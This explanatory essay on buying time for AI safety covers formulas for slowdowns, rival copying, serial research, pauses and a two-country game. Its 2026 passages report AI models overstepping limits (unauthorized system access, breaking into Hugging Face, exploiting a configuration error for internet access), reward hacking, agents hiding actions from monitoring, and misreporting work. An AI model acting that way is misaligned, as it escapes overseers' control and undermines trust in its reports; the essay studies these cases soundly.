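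Greenblatt and Larsen call this option "self immolation". Like Carlsmith, they see it as a way to free resources for safety research, which other developers could then use. Giving up first place would also be a sacrifice, and therefore a believable signal to governments and competitors that the company is seriously worried. Greenblatt and Larsen find it quite plausible that people will look back on this as the obviously moral choice. They compare it to refusing to take part in the Holocaust, which was right even though someone with fewer scruples would have taken the objector's place. But they think companies are very unlikely to do it, because chief executives push hard to stay ahead.

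One objection to slowing down is that a less careful developer then takes the lead. In Carlsmith's earlier example, the chance of extinction was 60 percent if the competitor built superintelligence and 50 percent if the country built it itself. On those numbers, dropping out makes extinction more likely unless the extra time and the safety research lower the risk from the competitor's superintelligence to below 50 percent.

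Whether they could do so depends a lot on whether the competitor would use the research. Greenblatt and Larsen think it plausible that competitors would fail to implement such methods, but they warn that this argument may be self-serving. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can use it to justify carrying on. A company could test the argument before relying on it by publishing safety methods now and seeing whether competitors adopt them.

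### When the rival copies the leader

If the rival's progress is independent of the leader's, slowing alone gains at most the lead, L, as the earlier formula showed.

Many rivals are not independent. They read the leader's papers, hire its staff, distill its models and sometimes steal its secrets, so a leader that slows down gives them less to copy. Suppose that when the leader delays itself by D months, the rival's date also moves by c × D months, where c is a number between 0 (the rival copies nothing) and 1 (it depends on the leader completely). The lead then shrinks by D − cD instead of by D, and the rival catches up when D − cD = L. The longest delay before that happens is

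**D = L / (1 − c)**

With a lead of six months, this gives:

| c | Rival's delay if the leader waits 6 months | Longest delay before the rival catches up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 months | 6 months |
| 0.25 | 1.5 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 4.5 months | 24 months |

These values of c are illustrative. In the earlier formula for the gain in margin, the leader's own delay x is D and the rival's delay y is cD, even though no one has acted against the rival.

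Copying makes so much difference because a leader that waits gives the rival nothing to copy. In this model, the leader can therefore wait until the date on which the rival would have crossed alone. With c = 0.5, a rival that will cross six months after the leader would have taken twelve months without copying. For the same reason, a thief that steals every new model within a week can seem to be only a week behind, even if it would need years to build the next model alone.

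Greenblatt and Larsen describe such a case when they discuss poor security. They argue that if Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms, and China's own research is slow, the US gives up almost nothing by slowing down early. American companies could then choose to go only as fast as China would by default. They might never formally pause, but they would have much more time in total. Lifland proposes a similar fallback. If negotiations with China fail, he wants American developers to go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down as well.

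In this model, better security doesn't extend the longest possible delay. Stopping leaks slows the rival, which increases the measured lead, but it also makes the rival less dependent on the leader. In the example with c = 0.5, perfect security would turn a six-month lead into a twelve-month one and reduce c to 0, but the leader could wait at most twelve months either way. Security is still worth having because it keeps dangerous models away from thieves and makes the lead easier to estimate.

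Greenblatt and Larsen make the case for matching China conditional on good coordination among American companies. A company on its own can't make much use of China's dependence, because it can wait only until the first rival catches up, and that may not be the rival that copies most. Suppose an American competitor is 3 months behind with c = 0.2, and a Chinese developer is 8 months behind with c = 0.6. If the leader waited, the Chinese developer would take 20 months to catch up, but the American one would take less than 4.

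The formula also treats c as fixed. A rival that notices the leader slowing could put more into its own research, which would reduce c just when the leader was relying on it. Estimating c in advance is also hard because it requires knowing how a rival would manage without help it has always had. If rivals mostly copy models that are on sale, a leader could push back the rival date without changing its own by delaying releases while it kept training at full speed.

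### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work more than once. To tell whether this delayed their frontier models, one would need to compare each company's original schedule with what happened, but neither publishes its schedule. The evidence is mostly the companies' own statements, plus the models they released afterward.

OpenAI's August pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted RL training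 for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned RL run for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs, other research and some work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI used the time to isolate the systems in which models run code, restrict their access to the internet and monitor more of their reasoning. It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, while many other Astra workloads waited. That order helps safety research gain on capability research even if both are delayed at first.

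There is some evidence that capability work slipped. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the runs that it held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so the delay affected the next models as well as the one nearly ready for release. But the company gave no figure for how much later those models would arrive. The lasting cost of monitoring could turn out to matter more than the pause. OpenAI estimated it at about 20 percent of the compute used to run the models being monitored. If a ten-week training run consisted entirely of such use, it would take twelve weeks on the same chips, and every later run would take longer too. (The ten weeks are an illustration.)

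Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after finding that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An RL environment is a set of tasks with the tools to attempt them and a way of scoring the results. Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It used the time to move risky tests into better-isolated systems and to build software that detects a model trying to escape its test environment. By August 31 most RL training had resumed. Anthropic did not say that the pause delayed any model, and a company that pauses only some environments can use its chips on the others.

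The same post describes two earlier slowdowns. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the tasks properly. Repeating that training presumably took about three days, so this delay is the easiest to measure and the smallest. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could win by cheating. The pause may not have delayed the own date at all, because models learn little of use from broken tasks and repairing them probably made later training more effective.

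Anthropic also redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring. Taking them off new features does little to delay the danger threshold. The company moved researchers out of pretraining and RL too, which does more to delay it, but didn't say how many.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted less than a month. OpenAI barred the models from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which uncovered several previously unknown flaws. It needed to do this kind of work, since a pilot review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to hide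 hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reported on the review in October. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

This stop was broader than the one in August because it covered all training of the most capable models. It very likely delayed some of that training by days or weeks. It is less clear how much it delayed reaching the danger threshold, since researchers could still analyze results, write code and plan the next runs.

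OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization and at telling users what sort of work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after the cancellation.

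The successor to GPT-6.1 suggests that shelving that model did not delay OpenAI's own progress by much. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had evidently kept making its models more capable while customers waited. It is unclear how much safer the extra weeks made the product. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a fault similar to one it had named in GPT-6.1. Because the comparison was with GPT-6, GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on the shelved GPT-6.1.

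In late November, Anthropic announced the longest delay. In February it had dropped a commitment to pause training under some conditions, but in September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called for slower capability progress. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) said that Anthropic had voluntarily moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its security and safety work was not good enough by then. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, paused the general release of new ones.

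Unlike the summer pauses, this delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic is using it to better protect model weights and improve alignment. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security, more than 100 other employees are following, and the company has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei says will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all.

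Of the 2026 cases, this one is the best evidence that a company moved its own date. Anthropic postponed the most expensive stage of training for a new generation of models and says it will not recover all the lost time. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, so Amodei has some reason to call the delay "very substantial". But it looks much smaller compared with the safety work that remains. In the first worked example, where safety work was a year late, even a full six-week delay would close only an eighth of the gap.

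Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post concedes that Anthropic had already told investors, in an October filing before its stock market listing, that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and that a false statement there could bring legal trouble. The filing makes it likely that Anthropic postponed the run, but not that the next model will come six weeks later than it otherwise would have. METR may be able to find out more, because Anthropic agreed in October to let it evaluate the company's models and safety practices. It would need to see the original training plan, the actual start date, and how much the small-scale research improved the run during the delay.

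## Speeding safety and defenses relative to capabilities

A developer has to watch its rivals if it slows down alone, but it can try to finish its safety work sooner whatever they do. In the formula for the gain in margin, each month taken off the ready date adds a full month. Those months are hard to get because much safety research also helps capabilities, and some of it takes just as long however many people work on it.

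### Differential technological development

The idea of putting protective work first predates today's AI companies. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but they can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in which order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

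Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, define the principle by timing. One technology can lower the risk from another, so governments and funders should try to change which comes first. The paper names three kinds of technology worth advancing. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous, defensive ones protect people from it, and substitutes provide similar benefits at lower risk. To apply the principle, somebody has to foresee what a technology will do and be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and their example is the preferential advancement of low-emission technologies. (In the peer-reviewed version of 2024 they renamed the principle "risk-sensitive innovation".)

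A measure counts as differential technological development if it makes protection arrive earlier relative to the danger. Delaying the danger also does this, so the term is broader than the third meaning of buying time, which covers only faster work on safety and defenses.

This foresight is hard even for Bostrom, who invented the principle. In the same 2002 paper, he listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help with other risks such as nanotechnology. Carlsmith and the AI 2040 scenario also put protection first, but they would hold superintelligence back.

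### Why "relative" matters

In the first worked example, the developer crosses the danger threshold in month 12 and safety work is good enough in month 24. A research result that brings both dates forward by four months moves them to months 8 and 20, and the margin stays at −12 months. If the same result brought the developer's crossing forward by only one month, the margin would improve to −9. In general, work that takes z months off the ready date and w months off the time to the first crossing improves the margin by z − w.

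Bostrom similarly concluded that developments that help offense and defense equally are neutral for security. He made an exception for responsible countries, since such developments could extend their superiority over potential enemies. As with chip controls, such a lead improves the margin only if the country uses it to slow down.

The size of w depends on who does the work. If the leader speeds up by three months, the first crossing comes three months sooner. A developer six months behind can speed up by the same amount without changing the date of the first crossing, provided the leader learns nothing from its work. Publishing that work makes the difference much smaller, because the leader can then use it too.

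Some researchers defend work that helps capabilities by saying that it helps alignment more. If they mean that it brings alignment forward by more months than it brings capabilities forward, and they are right, alignment gains time relative to capabilities. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects this argument in most cases. He thinks that such researchers use up scarce calendar time in exchange for the kind of alignment work that other people could do later.

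### Serial work

Soares illustrates this with an invented case in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people help. If all four start now and AGI is 26 years away, the safety work can be finished a year before AGI arrives. If a project immediately completed the 900 divisible person-years, nine-tenths of the total, but brought AGI forward by two years, AGI would arrive in year 24, a year before the four long pieces were finished.

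A simple formula gives the effect of extra labor when some steps must follow one another:

**time = W × (s + (1 − s)/k)**

W is how long the work would take at its present pace, s is the share of that time that goes to serial steps, and k is how many times faster the rest goes with more labor. Computer scientists use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. It assumes that the serial steps and the rest come one after the other, whereas they overlap in Soares's case. With W = 24 months, and shares chosen for illustration, the work takes this many months:

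| Speed-up of the divisible part | s = 0.1 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 13.2 | 15 | 18 |
| 10 times | 4.6 | 7.8 | 13.2 |
| Unlimited | 2.4 | 6 | 12 |

If a quarter of the time goes to serial steps, tenfold labor cuts 24 months to 7.8, and unlimited labor cuts them only to 6. After the tenfold increase, delaying the first crossing by two months therefore gains more time than adding any number of researchers. The developer in the worked example needs to be ready by month 12. With s = 0.25, it can meet that deadline by tripling the speed of the divisible part, but with s = 0.5, even tenfold labor is not enough.

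Nobody has measured s for alignment research. Soares expects it to be large because he thinks researchers still lack the right concepts. He points to general relativity, and to areas of mathematics where a new generation had to grow up with flawed concepts before it could replace them. He thinks the work of observing how current models behave is much easier to divide. One reader replied that theory is unusually serial and that engineering is much less so, as the faster technological progress of wartime suggests. But engineers can only divide a problem that somebody has specified, and another participant answered that alignment is far from that stage. A third thought a complete theory was unnecessary as long as each generation of AI systems is safe enough to help align the next. The historical cases establish that some fields needed decades of slow thinking. Whether alignment does too depends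 on how much theory a safe system requires, and people who build current systems tend to think less is needed than Soares does.

Capability research has serial steps too. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research organization Epoch AI, criticizes growth models in which more researchers can speed up progress without limit. He notes that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they don't duplicate each other's work. He adds that better tools can raise the limit. For instance, faster chips shorten each experiment, and better coordination lets more AI agents work on a project at once. So s can fall over time in both fields.

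Extra labor speeds up work more when that work is easier to divide. Suppose capability work would take 12 months with s = 0.1, and safety work 24 months with s = 0.25. Tenfold labor in both reduces these to 2.3 and 7.8 months. The developer then crosses the threshold less than a third of the way through its safety timetable, instead of halfway through.

### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a hard case because people who care about safety disagree on both z and w. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Safety researchers worked on it as a way to make AI systems do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT.

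Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thinks it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before implementing the basic solutions. For example, when a task is too complex for people to judge, they might have one AI system criticize another's answer, and training a model on the resulting judgments uses much the same methods as RLHF. If he is right, RLHF was an early serial step, and taking it sooner brought later steps forward. He also argues that others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate what models could do, making progress more abrupt once they found out.

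A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success. The critic guessed that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, had advanced capabilities as much as some $10 billion of investment. Christiano thinks that training on good sample dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF, and that ChatGPT became popular largely because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good the models already were. He was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised total AI investment by 2 to 5 percent, and guessed that an increase of that size could bring AGI forward by one to two weeks.

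On that guess, RLHF improved the margin if it brought the ready date forward by more than two weeks, even if it was entirely responsible for ChatGPT. If the guess is ten times too low, RLHF had to bring the date forward by 10 to 20 weeks. An early step in a long serial chain of research could plausibly have saved that much time. But it saved none if the chain doesn't lead to a solution, and some critics think it doesn't, because a capable enough system could learn to deceive the people who judge it. So people who agree on how much RLHF sped up AGI can still disagree about whether the research was worth doing.

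The claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway helps Christiano's case less than it seems to. If RLHF would have arrived at the same time without the safety researchers, they did no harm by developing it, but they also brought no safety work forward. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects both this claim and the argument about abrupt progress. It maintains that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify advancing capabilities. That seems right as a rule for individual researchers, because z and w are both guesses, and a researcher who wants to carry on can usually find values for them that justify doing so.

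### Safer systems and stronger defenses

Alignment research such as RLHF tries to make AI systems themselves safe. Other work tries to make society more robust against AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith lists several examples, including better computer security, monitoring for rogue AI activity, tools that detect manipulation, and faster diagnostics and vaccines against engineered diseases.

Defenses help even against a careless rival, because repairing a software flaw stops any attacker who relied on it, whether a criminal with a stolen model or a system that nobody controls. An alignment method, by contrast, works only on systems whose developers use it. But a superintelligence blocked by a defense could look for another route or persuade somebody to let it in. Carlsmith thinks that AI labor could in principle radically improve security if it could formally verify enough code, meaning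 prove mathematically that the code behaves as specified. Until then, defenses probably matter most for the earlier and more ordinary dangers.

A defense that lets society survive stronger attacks could also count as raising the danger threshold, which would make every developer cross it later. Adding that delay to the months taken off the ready date would count the same gain twice.

### The Glasswing head start

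Anthropic's Project Glasswing aims to fix software before attackers have equally good tools. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, explains that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in June.

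The partners found flaws very quickly, and by late May they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Mozilla was repairing its own code, though, and fixes came far more slowly in the more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic scanned, many of which depend on volunteers. By May 22 Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of these projects, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they couldn't keep up.

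The later totals are larger, but the number of patches is still small relative to the number of flaws found. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning had added 5,500 by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches, or about seven for every hundred flaws. The partner figures come from only 33 organizations, so the real totals are probably higher.

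*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much more critical. It examines Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings, which on November 2 listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 of them as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The ledger leaves out what partners repaired in their own code, and it probably misses some open-source fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Some findings also need no urgent repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low in severity. The count of 217 fixes is therefore a poor measure of the whole project, but Anthropic agrees with VulnCheck that fixing is the bottleneck.

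How long the head start lasted depends on who might attack. Amodei later said that Anthropic held Mythos back until June, about two months after the project began. That is less than the 90 days that people who find a flaw customarily wait before publishing it. Defenders kept some advantage for longer. In October, according to Punto Informatico, publicly available models still had restrictions on cyber work, while Mythos 5.1 was available only to security professionals whom Anthropic had vetted. Meanwhile, other developers were catching up. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three months after Glasswing began, and OpenAI warned about Astra in August. It is not known whether criminals had tools as good as Mythos by November or, if they did, when they got them. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, either because defenders stayed ahead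 or because most of these flaws were never very useful to attackers.

Glasswing combined a withheld release with faster defense, and it needed both. In the following illustration, attackers get a model when the public does, and repairs take six months from the day defenders get the model.

| Policy | Defenders start | Attackers have the model | Repairs finished | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
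| Release to everyone at once | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Withhold from everyone for 4 months | 4 | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| Give it to defenders, release after 4 months | 0 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| The same, with repairs twice as fast | 0 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

Withholding the model from everybody gains nothing here, because defenders start later too. Giving defenders early access gains four months, and faster repairs gain three more. A rival could undo part of this gain by releasing an equally capable model without safeguards in month 2. The margin in the last row would then be −1, and Anthropic couldn't improve it by waiting longer. A head start for defenders can last no longer than the developer's lead over the next company willing to release such a model.

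### Paying for safety

A patch protects only the people who install it, and an alignment method protects against a rival's systems only if the rival uses it. Using the method has drawbacks, which people in the field call the alignment tax. These can include extra compute (as with the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August), slower development or a less useful product.

Suppose a leader would cross the threshold in month 12 and a rival would cross in month 14. Researchers finish a good safety method in month 10, and using it delays a developer by three months. If both use it, they cross safely in months 15 and 17. If the rival refuses to use it, the rival crosses first, in month 14, and its crossing is no safer even though the method has been available for four months. The rival has no ready date until it agrees to use the method.

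If the method took one month instead of three, the leader could use it and still cross first, in month 13. The rival would have less reason to refuse, but still might. Making an existing method faster can therefore improve safety as much as inventing a new one.

Companies adopted RLHF without any such persuasion because it made their products better, though this usefulness to capabilities is also the main objection to it. Methods that only burden a developer have to spread in some other way, such as through law or pressure from customers. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, recasts the whole alignment problem as one of aligning a liberal society's institutions, including the market, with differential technological development. A law requiring the method in the example would protect against both developers' systems, and it would also act as a joint slowdown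 by delaying each developer by three months.

### Whether this counts as buying time

There is a good case for not calling faster safety work "buying time". Someone who hears that a project has bought six months will probably expect dangerous systems to arrive six months later, but faster safety work doesn't delay them. This matters for anything the project doesn't speed up, such as a law that takes 15 months to pass. The law would come in time if a delay moved the first crossing from month 12 to month 18. If researchers instead brought the ready date forward from month 24 to month 18, the first crossing would still happen in month 12 and the law would come too late, even though the margin is −6 in both cases.

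A delay also gives its extra days to every safety researcher at once. As an illustration, a researcher who expects to work on alignment for ten years before AGI arrives could contribute about as much by delaying AGI by 12 days, if 300 colleagues of equal ability used those days. (This treats all research as interchangeable.)

One reason to call faster safety work "buying time" is that finishing the work a month sooner improves its margin over capabilities as much as delaying capabilities by a month, and that margin decides whether the work is ready in time. Faster safety work also needs no agreement that could break down later. On balance, "saving time" would be the better phrase. "Buying time" is defensible when it refers to the time a particular piece of safety work needs, but it misleads a legislator who takes it to mean that there are six more months to act.

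### Moving researchers

This doubt does not arise when researchers move from capabilities to safety, because the move changes a capability date as well as the ready date. Suppose the developer in the first worked example has 100 capability researchers and 20 safety researchers, and moves 20 people from capabilities to safety. If capability progress is proportional to staff, the own date moves from month 12 to month 15. With s = 0.25, doubling the safety staff moves the ready date from month 24 to month 15, so the margin rises from −12 to 0. Nine of the twelve months gained come from the earlier ready date, because moving 20 people cuts the capability staff by a fifth but doubles the safety staff.

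Real transfers would gain less because capability research depends on chips as well as staff, and the remaining 80 people would share the same chips. Newcomers to safety also need time to become useful. If each of the 20 were only half as productive as an experienced safety researcher, the ready date would be month 18 and the margin −3. The developer's lead would shrink from six months to three either way.

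The gain on the capability side also depends on not refilling the posts of researchers who move to safety. A company that hires 20 new capability researchers the next month still benefits from a larger safety team, but its capabilities timeline soon returns to about where it was. Anthropic's transfers in late 2026 are hard to judge because outsiders would need to know how many replacements it hired.

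## Arguments about pauses

A pause in frontier development directly delays only the developers who take part, and people who argue about pauses often don't say which developers they have in mind. Opponents say that a pause only helps rivals, and supporters say that it buys time for safety. Each claim is true of only some pauses.

### "A pause only helps the rival"

The opponents' claim needs several premises:

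- One side pauses and the other doesn't.
- The pause lasts longer than the lead of the side that pauses.
- The rival can keep up its pace without new work from the leader to copy.
- It is worse for the rival to cross the danger threshold first.

In the first worked example, the developer would cross in month 12 and its rival in month 18, with safety work ready in month 24. If the developer pauses alone for 18 months, the first crossing is delayed by only six months, because the rival still crosses in month 18. Even this pause gains some time, so it does more than help the rival.

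The third premise is doubtful for China. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the US slows China too. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

In a joint slowdown the first premise is false, but the rival may still gain something. A 12-month delay for both developers preserves the leader's six-month lead, but a shared ceiling on capabilities does not. If both governments keep the ceiling just below the danger threshold until month 30, the leader reaches the ceiling in about month 12 and the rival in about month 18, and both wait. When the governments lift the ceiling, the two developers cross the threshold together. The margin has risen from −12 months to +6, but the leader has lost its six-month lead.

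This loss of the lead may make an agreement possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) suggests that China might accept a joint regime partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) reports two commentators' objection that China won't sign a deal that keeps it behind, and the US will insist on staying ahead. If they are right, there may be no deal that both would accept. Mowshowitz replies that many agreements looked impossible for this reason until the parties signed them.

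Someone who mainly fears Chinese dominance can therefore object to a joint ceiling without being wrong about the dates. Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off.

### "A pause buys time for safety"

For the supporters' claim to hold, the pause has to delay the first crossing, and safety work has to continue in the meantime. Suppose a joint pause lasts x months and safety work proceeds at a fraction f of its normal pace. The first crossing comes x months later, but the ready date slips by (1 − f) × x months. As long as the pause ends before the safety work is finished,

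**gain in margin = f × x**

In the worked example, a 12-month joint pause raises the margin from −12 months to 0 if safety work continues at full speed, and to −6 if it continues at half speed. If safety work stops too, the first crossing moves to month 24 and the ready date to month 36, so the margin stays at −12. If developers instead moved idle capability researchers to safety and raised the pace of that work by half, the same pause would bring the margin to +6.

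A badly written rule could easily make f small. Much alignment research involves training models and seeing how they behave, so a ban on all large training runs would stop some of that research. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting" (stopping dangerous development) from "green-lighting" (allowing the next step once it is safe enough). He wants a regime to provide for both, with standards that apply again at each new level of capability. He thinks a single pause followed by an unrestricted race is a poor model.

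Some advocates of a shutdown don't want alignment research to continue. According to Carlsmith, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people can solve alignment later. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the biological methods, and the enhanced people would then have to grow up and do the work. A two-year pause would do little for this plan, but it might be very useful to someone who expects today's researchers and AI systems to make progress on alignment.

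Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough even with AI help. He told Rodriguez and Cox that developers will probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different architecture. This argument supports a long pause only if researchers keep working during it.

### Why two countries might both hold back

Carlsmith's example of two countries also bears on joint slowdowns. One country puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and only 10 percent if neither rushes. Carlsmith argues that such a race may be a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if it expects the other to. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither rushed.

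To see why, one has to put values on the worlds in which people survive. Suppose the country values a world under its own leadership at 100, one under its competitor's leadership at 50, a shared one at 75, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. (Carlsmith gives the three risks. The values and the even odds are illustrations.) The country's expected values are then:

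| | Competitor holds back | Competitor rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 35 |

The country should do whatever its competitor does, rushing if the competitor rushes (35 versus 20) and holding back if the competitor holds back (67.5 versus 50). If the competitor sees its own choices the same way, neither has a reason to change course once both hold back. On these numbers, the country should hold back if it thinks its competitor is more than about 46 percent likely to do so.

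Several beliefs would undo this:

- The country thinks its own rush carries a risk below about 32 percent. It then prefers to rush even if its competitor waits.
- It values a world led by its competitor at less than about 11, and a shared world at halfway between that and 100. Sharing is then too unattractive to wait for.
- It thinks that slowing down would leave the risk above 33 percent.

If both countries hold any one of these beliefs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and they need a way to bind each other. The last belief relates to the earlier point about safety research, because the 10 percent figure assumes that a slowdown makes superintelligence safer. If safety work also stopped, the risk might stay near 50 percent, and neither country would have much reason to wait.

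A government that sees no extinction risk and expects to win the race would refuse an agreement even if nobody could break it. Carlsmith regards such a government as a serious problem because it fits neither game.

Other beliefs make cooperation easier. Suppose that both countries build superintelligence, that their safety efforts fail independently, and that either failure is fatal. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. If both rush, the outcome is worth 15 to the country, less than the 20 it gets by holding back alone, so it should hold back whatever its competitor does.

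Inspections give each country more confidence that the other is holding back, and they reduce the harm from misplaced trust. If a country discovers cheating early enough to rejoin the race on equal terms, it ends up with about 35 instead of 20, the same as if it had rushed from the start, so it loses nothing by trying to cooperate.

### How a joint slowdown erodes

Inspectors can count chips and visit data centers, but they can't easily tell whether a few dozen researchers are working on better algorithms in secret. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less compute, so a hidden project with few chips can gradually catch up with a leader that has stopped. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months. If a hidden project has a share p of the leader's compute, and the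 compute needed halves every h months, the earlier formula for a shortage of chips gives a catch-up time of

**h × log₂(1/p) months**

A project with 10 percent of the compute needs 3.3 halvings, and one with 1 percent needs 6.6. Amodei more recently guessed that costs fall fourfold a year, which means they halve every six months.

| Time for the compute needed to halve | Project with 10% of the compute | Project with 1% |
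| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months (Amodei's 2025 guess) | 20 months | 40 months |
| 8 months (Ho and colleagues) | 27 months | 53 months |
| 16 months (half the pace Ho and colleagues found) | 53 months | 106 months |

These estimates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the project with 10 percent of the compute could be 17 to 47 months behind. AI systems that automate research could also speed up progress beyond any rate in the table.

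A pause could also slow algorithmic progress a great deal. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and some ideas work only at a large scale. A hidden project would have few chips for such experiments and could recruit fewer people, and it might have no new results from the leaders to copy. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause significantly reduces overall capability work and the compute available for experiments. He guesses overall that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophic AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, and potentially for a fair amount longer.

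Green-lighting makes the problem harder. Within one country, a company can show a regulator its secret methods and trust it not to pass them on to competitors. An international regulator would have inspectors from rival states. If the US had to reveal its algorithms to prove that its next model was safe, it would expect China to learn them, and any hidden Chinese project could then use them. The countries could instead stop all development and share nothing, but they would then have no agreed way to start again.

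### AI 2040: Plan A

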